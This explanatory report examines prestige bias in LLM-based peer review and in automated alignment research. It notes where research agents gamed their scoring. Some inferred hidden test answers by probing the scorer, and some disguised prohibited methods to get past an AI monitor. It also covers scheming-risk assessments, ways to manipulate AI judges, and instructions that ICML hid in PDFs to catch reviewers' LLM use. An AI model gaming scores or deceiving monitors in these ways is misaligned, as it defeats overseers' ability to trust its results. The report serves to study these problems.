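# Prestige Bias in Automated Review of AI Safety Research

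## What prestige bias is, and how AI systems came to review research

Prestige bias is the tendency to judge research partly by who produced it. Sociologists have studied it in human reviewers since the 1960s. It is now a concern in automated review too, because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to review papers for conferences and journals and to criticise research by other AI systems.

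Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for prestige bias in *Prestige over merit*. They removed the authors' names from a recent article in the journal PNAS and asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini to score its quality from 1 to 100. They sent the same text repeatedly with different affiliation lines. One request listed Harvard University, for example, and another listed Bridgewater State University, a public university about 30 miles away. They repeated the test with ten papers, four universities and 40 invented author names. In the physical, biological and social sciences alike, the model gave lower quality scores to papers with less prestigious affiliations.

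Here, an AI reviewer is an LLM that someone asks to score, rank, criticise or approve a piece of research. A status cue, such as the affiliation line, is information about who did the work (a name, institution, rank or publication record) rather than what the work says. Prestige bias is a change in the verdict caused by a status cue when the content stays the same. Howell and colleagues measured it with an audit experiment, in which a tester shows a reviewer the same document several times and changes only one feature. The design comes from studies of hiring, where researchers sent employers job applications under different names. Those studies needed many different CVs because an employer would notice receiving the same one twice. GPT-4o-mini keeps no memory between separate requests, so a tester can send it the same manuscript thousands of times.

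Journals and conferences have an older remedy, which is to hide the authors' identities from reviewers. Under single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. Under double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. People disagree about which is better. *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (Tomkins and Heavlin, 2017) explains that knowing the authors may help a reviewer put the work in perspective, or may lead the reviewer to grade past performance instead of the paper. Both could happen in the same review. The definition of prestige bias covers a change that a tester can measure, whether or not the change is a mistake.

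### Experiments on human reviewers

The best-known experiment on prestige bias in computer science took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining that had always used single-blind review. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the programme committee into two halves, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half. The team estimated each paper's quality from the scores of the reviewers who could not see this information, then calculated how likely the other reviewers were to give a positive score after adjusting for that quality.

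Having a famous author, defined as someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications overall, multiplied a paper's odds of a positive score by 1.63. Having an author from a top-50 university multiplied them by 1.58, and having one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10. If a paper with no author from those companies had a 25% chance of a positive score, a paper of the same estimated quality with such an author would have about a 41% chance.

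The experiment's design has weaknesses. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so the estimate of quality is noisy. If papers from the big companies were slightly better in ways that two reviews missed, the difference would appear in the analysis as an effect of prestige. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for. Those who could see authors' names bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9, and favoured top universities and companies, so the two groups may have differed in which kinds of reviewers read a Google paper. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. Tomkins and his co-authors also ended the experiment before the reviewers discussed the papers, so their results cover scores and not acceptances.

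A study that uses a single paper avoids most of these problems. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance manuscript that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the institution stayed constant. The editor of a finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports. Reviewers saw Smith's name on the manuscript, Inoua's name, or no name.

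The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, because they agreed to review the paper before learning whose it was. Of those who then saw Inoua's name on the manuscript, 65.4% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 22.6% of those who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions.

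The effect is very large, but so is the difference in prestige between a laureate and a novice, and few submissions carry a laureate's name. The study also used only one manuscript, so it cannot show how much the effect varies between papers. The evidence for the novice's penalty is weaker than the evidence for the laureate's bonus. In another arm of the study, the invitation to review named Inoua, and the people who accepted it were more lenient reviewers. With that self-selection included, Inoua's disadvantage against an anonymous submission was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained significant.

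Kanu Okike, a physician in Honolulu, and colleagues ran a similar trial at an orthopaedics journal. They fabricated a manuscript and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reported that 87% of reviewers recommended acceptance when they could see the names, against 68% when they could not. The team had also planted five subtle errors, and the two groups caught equally many. But both groups found fewer than one of the five on average, as Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), so the trial could not show much of a difference in how closely they checked the paper. The trial had 119 reviewers and no version with obscure authors, so it cannot separate the effect of fame from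 the effect of seeing any name at all.

Other researchers have found little evidence of the bias. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines, from astronomy to public health, to rate an abstract. Each scientist saw it attributed to a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one abroad. The groups' average ratings differed by at most about a quarter of a point on a 16-point scale. Two of the 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, and one of those went against the prestigious university.

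This result is precise and comes from a large sample, so it deserves as much weight as the more striking ones. However, the cue was mild and the raters had nothing at stake, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be larger in real reviewing. In the human studies, verdicts shifted substantially with a laureate's name on a full manuscript but barely with a university's name on an abstract, so the size of the bias probably depends heavily on the cue and the task.

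The results of a newer field experiment fall somewhere in between. Tim Pleskac and colleagues, in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, had 530 conference submissions reviewed under both single-blind and double-blind systems, and found that single-blind review favoured papers with more senior co-authors. The top-rated submissions under the two systems overlapped by only 40%, partly because reviewing is noisy whatever the reviewers know. A single paper faring better under a famous name therefore doesn't establish bias. Telling bias from noise takes many papers, or many readings of one.

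The sociologist Robert Merton described the wider pattern in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. Well-known scientists get more credit than little-known ones for comparable work, and that credit brings resources and attention that make their next success easier. *The present and future of peer review* warns that small biases can accumulate into large disparities, so even a slight bias in each review can matter.

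### How AI entered peer review

Conferences turned to AI because submissions were growing faster than the number of reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to handle them.

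ICLR, a third big conference, began cautiously in 2025 with an AI agent that commented on the reviews while people judged the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built the agent from five LLMs, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. It read each human review alongside the paper and flagged vague criticism, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and neither the authors nor the area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend decisions) could see it. The feedback influenced what reviewers wrote. They updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% of reviews in a randomly chosen control group that received none.

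AAAI went further for its 2026 conference, giving every paper that entered full review, 22,977 in all, one review written entirely by AI and labelled as such. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check results and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, but the people who decided which papers went forward could read its reviews.

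Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest margin for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI was more likely to overemphasize minor issues. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong feelings may be over-represented. Among the reviewers and chairs, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Even a share as modest as 13.8% could affect many papers at a conference of this size.

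Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, writes that leading economics journals also began using AI review in 2026. They use Refine.ink, a start-up's AI refereeing tool, to assess the technical quality of manuscripts before publication. This is closer to approving papers than anything AI does at ICLR or AAAI.

Some reviewers also use LLMs on their own, outside these official systems. The best evidence on this practice comes from a randomised experiment that Kim and colleagues ran with the organisers of ICML 2026. The conservative policy banned LLMs from every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors were willing to accept either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth, 1,686 papers, to the conservative policy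 and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the conservative policy and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said that they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it forbade. To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs for any LLM reading them to put two particular phrases into the review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* counts 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, which is far below the rates in the survey even though the survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had caught. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified only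 about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the permissive policy. Such programs make mistakes, but the gap suggests that the ban did change behaviour, and Kim and colleagues argue that non-compliance alone cannot explain the near-zero effect on decisions.

The experiment hardly tests for prestige bias. ICML hides authors' identities from reviewers, and even the permissive policy officially left the verdict to people. An acceptance rate is also an average, so it would not change if an LLM nudged reviewers towards some authors and away from others by the same amount.

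Kim and colleagues found that most major computer science conferences either ban LLMs in reviewing or allow only limited uses such as polishing. For 2026, ICLR made reviewers responsible for anything an LLM contributed to their reviews. QIP, a quantum information conference, has a comparatively liberal rule for 2027. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* lets reviewers use generative AI as an aid if they evaluate the submission themselves, verify any AI analysis they rely on, and disclose the use on the review form. Such rules make a person responsible for the review, but they do little about a preference in the model that the person has not noticed.

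### Where AI safety research appears

AAAI, ICML and ICLR all use double-blind review, so an AI that reads their submissions sees few status cues unless it can recognise the work. AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, often appears on websites that credit its authors. Anthropic publishes interpretability papers on its Transformer Circuits site and shorter reports on its Alignment Science blog. Researchers inside and outside the companies post results on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where the top of each post shows the author's name or pseudonym and the post's score from readers' votes. Nobody keeps a complete register of the field's output, so any estimate of how much appears this way rests on impression. Some of the work later goes to a double-blind conference, but by then the signed version is already public.

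An AI reviewer given such a page also receives its status cues, including the web address and byline. This kind of review is likely to become more common as automated alignment researchers, AI agents that run and report alignment experiments with little human direction, produce more work to check. Deleting the byline may not be enough to hide the source, since a report on experiments inside a company's unreleased model reveals the laboratory through its subject.

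## Where automated review makes decisions in alignment research

Developers of automated alignment researchers (AARs) have begun to let other AI systems decide what happens to the AARs' work. Prestige bias can affect such a decision only if the reviewer sees a status cue, and it does lasting harm only if nothing outside the review later exposes the mistake. The same is true of persuasive writing. The main decisions differ in what the reviewer sees and in whether a mistake would later be exposed.

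| Decision | What could sway the reviewer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research direction | Who proposed it, and how well they argue for it | Results, but only for directions that someone tries |
| Selecting papers to read | Authors, institutions and abstracts | Usually none, since nobody learns what an unread paper would have added |
| Approving a method before it runs | The written proposal and any names in it | The code, and later the results of approved methods |
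| Scoring results | Very little, if a program tests the trained model directly | Test data that the researcher never sees |
| Combining findings into an overall safety assessment | The names and the prose in every report | No safe test before deployment |

An overall safety assessment is an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. The term comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear criterion for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no such criterion, so reasonable experts may disagree.

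In 2026 Anthropic published two automated research systems that make alignment problems as crisp as possible.

### The weak-to-strong researcher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the open problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

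The team measured success by "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's test score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on the correct answers. If the teacher score is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student score of 75% gives a PGR of 0.75, and a student score of 60% gives a PGR of 0.

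Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they spent a combined 800 hours inventing new methods, while the researchers only tuned known ones.

A remote server calculated each score by comparing the submitted predictions with answers that the agents could not see. It did not use any description of the method, so neither a famous name nor a confident write-up could raise the score. The agents found other ways to raise it. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Agents also worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks.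 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the company disqualified the entries it caught and that people still need to inspect both results and methods.

People also chose the research directions by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without those starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. The researchers had expected some of the successful directions to fail. An expert's hunch about a direction can be wrong, and here an experiment that took few resources could correct it. If an AI reviewer had rejected those directions in advance, nobody would have learned that they worked.

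A high PGR on one dataset did not guarantee a high PGR on other tasks. The agents' best method scored 0.94 when the team moved it to maths problems but only 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made the strong model worse on coding. The team then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. Neither this one failed attempt nor the 0.97 shows whether the agents' methods work at scale.

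Accounts of this test also differ. Anthropic's summary calls the tested idea the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production. The technical post calls it one of the top-performing ideas, with a PGR of 0.78. An AI reviewer that read only the summary would wrongly conclude that the 0.97 method had been put through this test and failed.

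### The system for ten alignment failures

The second system, from August 2026, has more points at which one AI system reviews another's work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AARs look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of retraining a small open model on one GPU.

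At the start of a run, four "librarian" agents searched the web for earlier work and wrote a shared survey, with a summary and a recipe for each method. The papers they found carried status cues, and some of these passed into the survey. An AAR added one entry during a run, and its source line names the company Thinking Machines Lab.

No benchmark scored the choice of papers, though it seems to matter. Without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model's sycophancy score and a perfect one, compared with 20.7% for agents without a survey. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

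The agents also stayed close to well-known work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. A technique may dominate because it works best or because its authors are well known, and this experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The scores did correct some early preferences, as when the agents working on jailbreaks switched to a different training method once it performed better.

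Some runs included an explicit status cue. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, and gave one idea to each of 30 fresh runs. The briefing attributed the idea to "an experienced alignment researcher". These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. No agent received the same idea under a novice's name, so this was not an audit experiment. The briefing also told agents to implement the idea faithfully before trying anything else, so the fact that they followed it at first is not evidence of deference. The briefing does show how easily a status cue can enter a prompt when nobody is studying prestige.

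Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a "mini-paper". The instructions asked for a neutral abstract with "no selling and no claimed outcome". The system then froze the text so the agent could not change its reasoning to fit the results. One monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code to check that the method did not use benchmark data, copy answers from the AAR or another frontier model, or use a larger model to generate data. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if they differed materially. The mini-papers cited at least five earlier works, so they contained some names, but the monitors had fairly clear-cut questions that they could answer from the code.

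A few agents tried to mislead the reviewer. A later check of all 1,601 proposed methods found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, but eight had disguised a prohibited plan. One of the eight reasoned that it could defend its training data as "a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. None of those eight methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true number of cheating cases could be higher, because the check relied on Claude reading the agents' reasoning. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

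Two additional runs used a much vaguer test for approval. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge approved a method only if it rated the idea as sufficiently surprising, and agents could revise and resubmit as often as they liked. LLM judges did rate the winning methods as more novel, with novelty scores rising from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the response. The novel method was much safer on power seeking than the winners of the ordinary runs, but worse on sycophancy. The rejected proposals were never run, so nobody knows whether the judge rejected something better.

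For the approved methods, a separate evaluator loaded the trained model and calculated how much of the available improvement it had achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

Gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The leaderboard ranked methods by the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Another benchmark was kept in a part of the computer that the agents could not read. For all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark.

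An LLM still grades the answers in some of these benchmarks, and in the Petri tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 both stages the conversations and scores them. These judges see the trained model's output but not the name or argument of whoever designed its training. An agent could still try to influence them by training the model to produce text that manipulates a judge, and the cheating monitor looked for this. Prestige has little chance to alter a score in this system, but it could more easily influence which ideas get scored at all.

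### Why errors on fuzzy tasks go unnoticed

There is no leaderboard for overall safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the work. They say the assessment should give a calibrated probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. "Calibrated" means that events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time.

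Their argument starts from the problem of measurement. Researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They must then make a fuzzy judgement about how far the results apply to the system they care about.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. In alignment, an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

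Training makes such errors harder to find. If people reward an AI agent for research that looks correct to them, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, 50 of which a reviewer would catch, and training eliminates 45 of those 50. The agent now makes only 55 mistakes, but the reviewer will catch just five of them, compared with half before training. A reviewer who finds few problems in the agent's work may trust it too much.

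This step of the argument depends on how well people can judge the task. Where they can recognise good work, the same training would produce better research. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for. They also expect agents to produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

The last step concerns mistakes that many pieces of research share. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an AI agent is not scheming. Together, the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but much less so if they all rely on the same unproven theory of how AI agents behave.

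Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that an agent is scheming, and that each paper testing it would always give a reassuring result if it is safe, but only half the time if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose the papers share a theory that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten results will be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The same ten results would then leave the probability of scheming at about 9%. Even if every paper reported its experiment accurately, anyone who treated the results as independent would underestimate the risk.

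AI agents may share more mistakes than human researchers do, because many of them are copies of one model or learned from similar data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same answer and implies that any number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

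Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Different types of AI judge can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a commercial "decision model". Looking for contradictions between models can expose some mistakes, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this fails when the models share an error that is consistent with all their other answers.

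Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss prestige, but one can infer from their argument that an AI reviewer's preference for high-status authors or confident writing could be one of these shared errors. If a model has such a preference, its copies will probably have it too, so averaging several copies' answers would not remove it. AARs that train on the reviewer's approval might also learn to cite famous laboratories or write more confidently. In the example of the ten papers, the shared assumption might be that one laboratory's work is reliable. All of this depends on whether AI reviewers have the preference and how strong it is.

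Prestige bias could do the most damage when an AI agent selects papers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. If the agent favours famous laboratories, the people writing the assessment may never see a paper that would have changed their minds.

### Safety assessments in practice

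AI systems have begun to review the risk assessments that companies publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines many kinds of evidence into a series of claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment. The report carries Anthropic's name, which is a status cue, and Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the reviewer is also connected to the author.

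The outside check on that assessment was limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. An independent reader working only from the report can find gaps in its argument but can't discover evidence it leaves out.

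Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The disclosures improved the assessment, but they came after Anthropic had already relied on the more optimistic one.

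### The case for automating well-specified problems

Chen and colleagues accept that automated research can be dangerous where human judgement is unreliable, but argue that their own problem is different. They write in the blog version of their report that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Joe Carlsmith makes a broader case for optimism in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

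The August system's results support this view for narrow problems. Its methods worked on hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. In an early trial on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for ways to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best method it found closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

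Yet someone still has to interpret the benchmark results, and several examples from the same study show how difficult that can be. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well as the winner in Petri's simulated conversations, so a higher rank did not always mean a safer model.

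Anthropic's summary also says that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The full paper says that the methods "largely" preserved capabilities, and its appendix reports that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods. On five of the ten failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The evaluator still passed these methods on its check of general abilities because, with only 200 test questions, it could not distinguish drops of that size from chance. The summary's claim is reasonable if it means that no drop was statistically significant, but not if it means that nothing got worse.

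Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Anthropic likewise expects that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. So both sides agree that crisp tasks are safer to automate, but it remains unclear how much of alignment research can become crisp. Choosing the benchmarks and deciding how much weight to give their results in a safety assessment are still fuzzy tasks, and whoever does them will usually be reading a report that carries a laboratory's name.

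## The effect of an author's institution and reputation on AI reviewers

Most audits find that AI reviewers favour prestigious authors, though some find no detectable effect. In the largest experiment, a university's name changed the score by only about 1%. In other tests, stating directly that the author was eminent or obscure had a bigger effect.

### How much a university's name changes the score

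Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini two roles in their experiment with ten PNAS papers. As an editor, it scored a paper's quality and decided whether to reject it without review. As a reviewer, it read recent PNAS abstracts from the same field, then gave its own quality score, wrote comments and recommended acceptance or rejection. The team ran every combination of paper, author name and university 50 times for each of these five tasks. Including some anonymous versions for comparison, they collected 402,500 responses.

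Besides comparing Harvard with Bridgewater State, the team compared Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, another little-known public university. Both universities in each pair are in the same state, so geography is unlikely to explain a difference in their scores.

A low-prestige affiliation lowered the editor's score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, or 0.8 and 0.5 points for a paper scored 80. The reviewer recommended rejection 7.2% of the time, up from 6.7%. The editor's rejection rate barely changed, but it had little room to change because GPT-4o-mini never rejected a physical or social science paper at that stage.

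Some of these results are much firmer than others. A test at the usual 5% level has a one-in-20 chance of finding an effect that isn't there. Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests on the separate scientific fields, which would give about a 96% chance of at least one false alarm if no effects existed and the tests were independent. They therefore used Holm's correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and holds the strongest to a threshold of 5% divided by the number of tests. The threshold loosens slightly for each later result, and the procedure stops at the first one that fails.

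The penalty in the editor's scores remains significant after this correction in all three fields, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. The penalty in the reviewer's scores remains significant only in the physical sciences. The overall rise in rejections has an uncorrected p-value of 0.045, which is barely significant even as a single test, and no individual field shows a reliable rise.

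One reliable result about rejections is that women fared worse relative to men at the low-prestige universities than at the high-prestige ones, by 1.6 percentage points. The gap between men and women within either group was not reliable by itself.

In September 2025, Howell and colleagues wrote that papers from low-prestige universities faced a "significantly higher risk of rejection". Their corrected August 2026 version describes most of the rejection effects as fragile, but other papers on AI review still cite the stronger claim.

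All 402,500 responses concern the same ten papers, so they can't show how much the bias varies across research. PNAS had already published all ten, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to change more decisions on weaker manuscripts, but they haven't tested any.

GPT-4o-mini recommended rejecting 8.2% of the anonymous versions, a higher share than of the versions with a named author. In the regression, the difference is 1.7 percentage points for a man with a typically white American name at Harvard or Stanford. The coefficients imply a difference of about 1.2 points for the same man at one of the little-known universities. Naming any author apparently lowered the rejection rate, so comparing a famous author with an anonymous one would overstate the effect of fame.

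### Prestige compared with quality

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) compares the effect of prestige with that of a paper's quality in an economics experiment. The team used 30 papers, with nine each from leading, mid-ranked and low-ranked journals and three written by OpenAI's o1 model. They combined the papers with different names and affiliations to make 9,030 versions, and had GPT-4o-mini assess each version three times.

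One question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, was whether the paper would get past the first screening at a top journal. A Harvard affiliation added 0.21 points compared with no affiliation, and a famous economist's name added 0.38 points compared with a lower-ranked economist's. As in the PNAS experiment, anonymous papers did worse than papers by obscure authors, although there were only 30 anonymous versions.

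These effects are tiny compared with the 3.99-point gap between papers from leading and low-ranked journals. GPT-4o-mini could easily spot weak papers, and a famous name would not have made up the difference. But papers from leading journals scored only 0.16 points higher than those from mid-ranked journals, less than half the effect of a famous name. Prestige would therefore matter most when the reviewer is choosing between competent papers, which is also when its judgement of quality is least helpful. The exact ratio is uncertain because journal rank is an imperfect measure of quality and each group had only nine papers.

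Pataranutaporn and colleagues also asked for recommendations like a real referee's. Authors at Harvard, MIT or the London School of Economics were about 2 percentage points more likely than those with no listed affiliation to receive an acceptance with at most very minor revisions. The team then described a top journal's standards in more detail and added a sentence saying that papers by well-known authors are more likely to receive "attention and scrutiny". The advantage for Harvard and MIT remained. A model could read that sentence as a reason to take famous authors more seriously, so this result is weak evidence that warnings fail.

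The main effects on scores remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. According to Howell and colleagues, a later version of the study covers over 1,000 economics papers and several models, and again finds higher ratings for work attributed to elite institutions and leading male economists.

### What a single score can hide

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest audit of models. The team asked nine models to rate 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected, from 1 to 10. The models saw each paper's full text with one invented author, who worked either at one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT or Tsinghua University, or at one of eight lower-ranked universities, such as the University of Lagos or Savannah State University. Each institution had a male and a female invented author,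 which allowed 256 comparisons between stronger and weaker institutions for every paper.

The two versions received the same score in 65% to 97% of these comparisons, depending on the model. When the scores differed, the version with the stronger institution got the higher score more often in all nine models.

The score that a model prints is its hard rating. Before printing it, the model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the hard rating is the most likely one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a soft rating, which averages all ten scores according to their probabilities:

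Soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

P(6), for example, is the probability the model gives to a score of 6 after writing its comments on the paper. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to a 6 and 10% to a 7 when the author is from Lagos, and 85% and 15% when the author is from MIT. The hard rating is 6 in both cases, which counts as a tie, but the soft rating rises from 6.10 to 6.15, which counts as a win for MIT.

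The table shows the results for the papers that ICLR had accepted. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons won by the stronger institution, won by the weaker one, and tied.

| Model | Hard rating (stronger / weaker / tie) | Soft rating (stronger / weaker / tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 / 76.9 | 52.8 / 44.5 / 2.7 |
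| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | Not reported |

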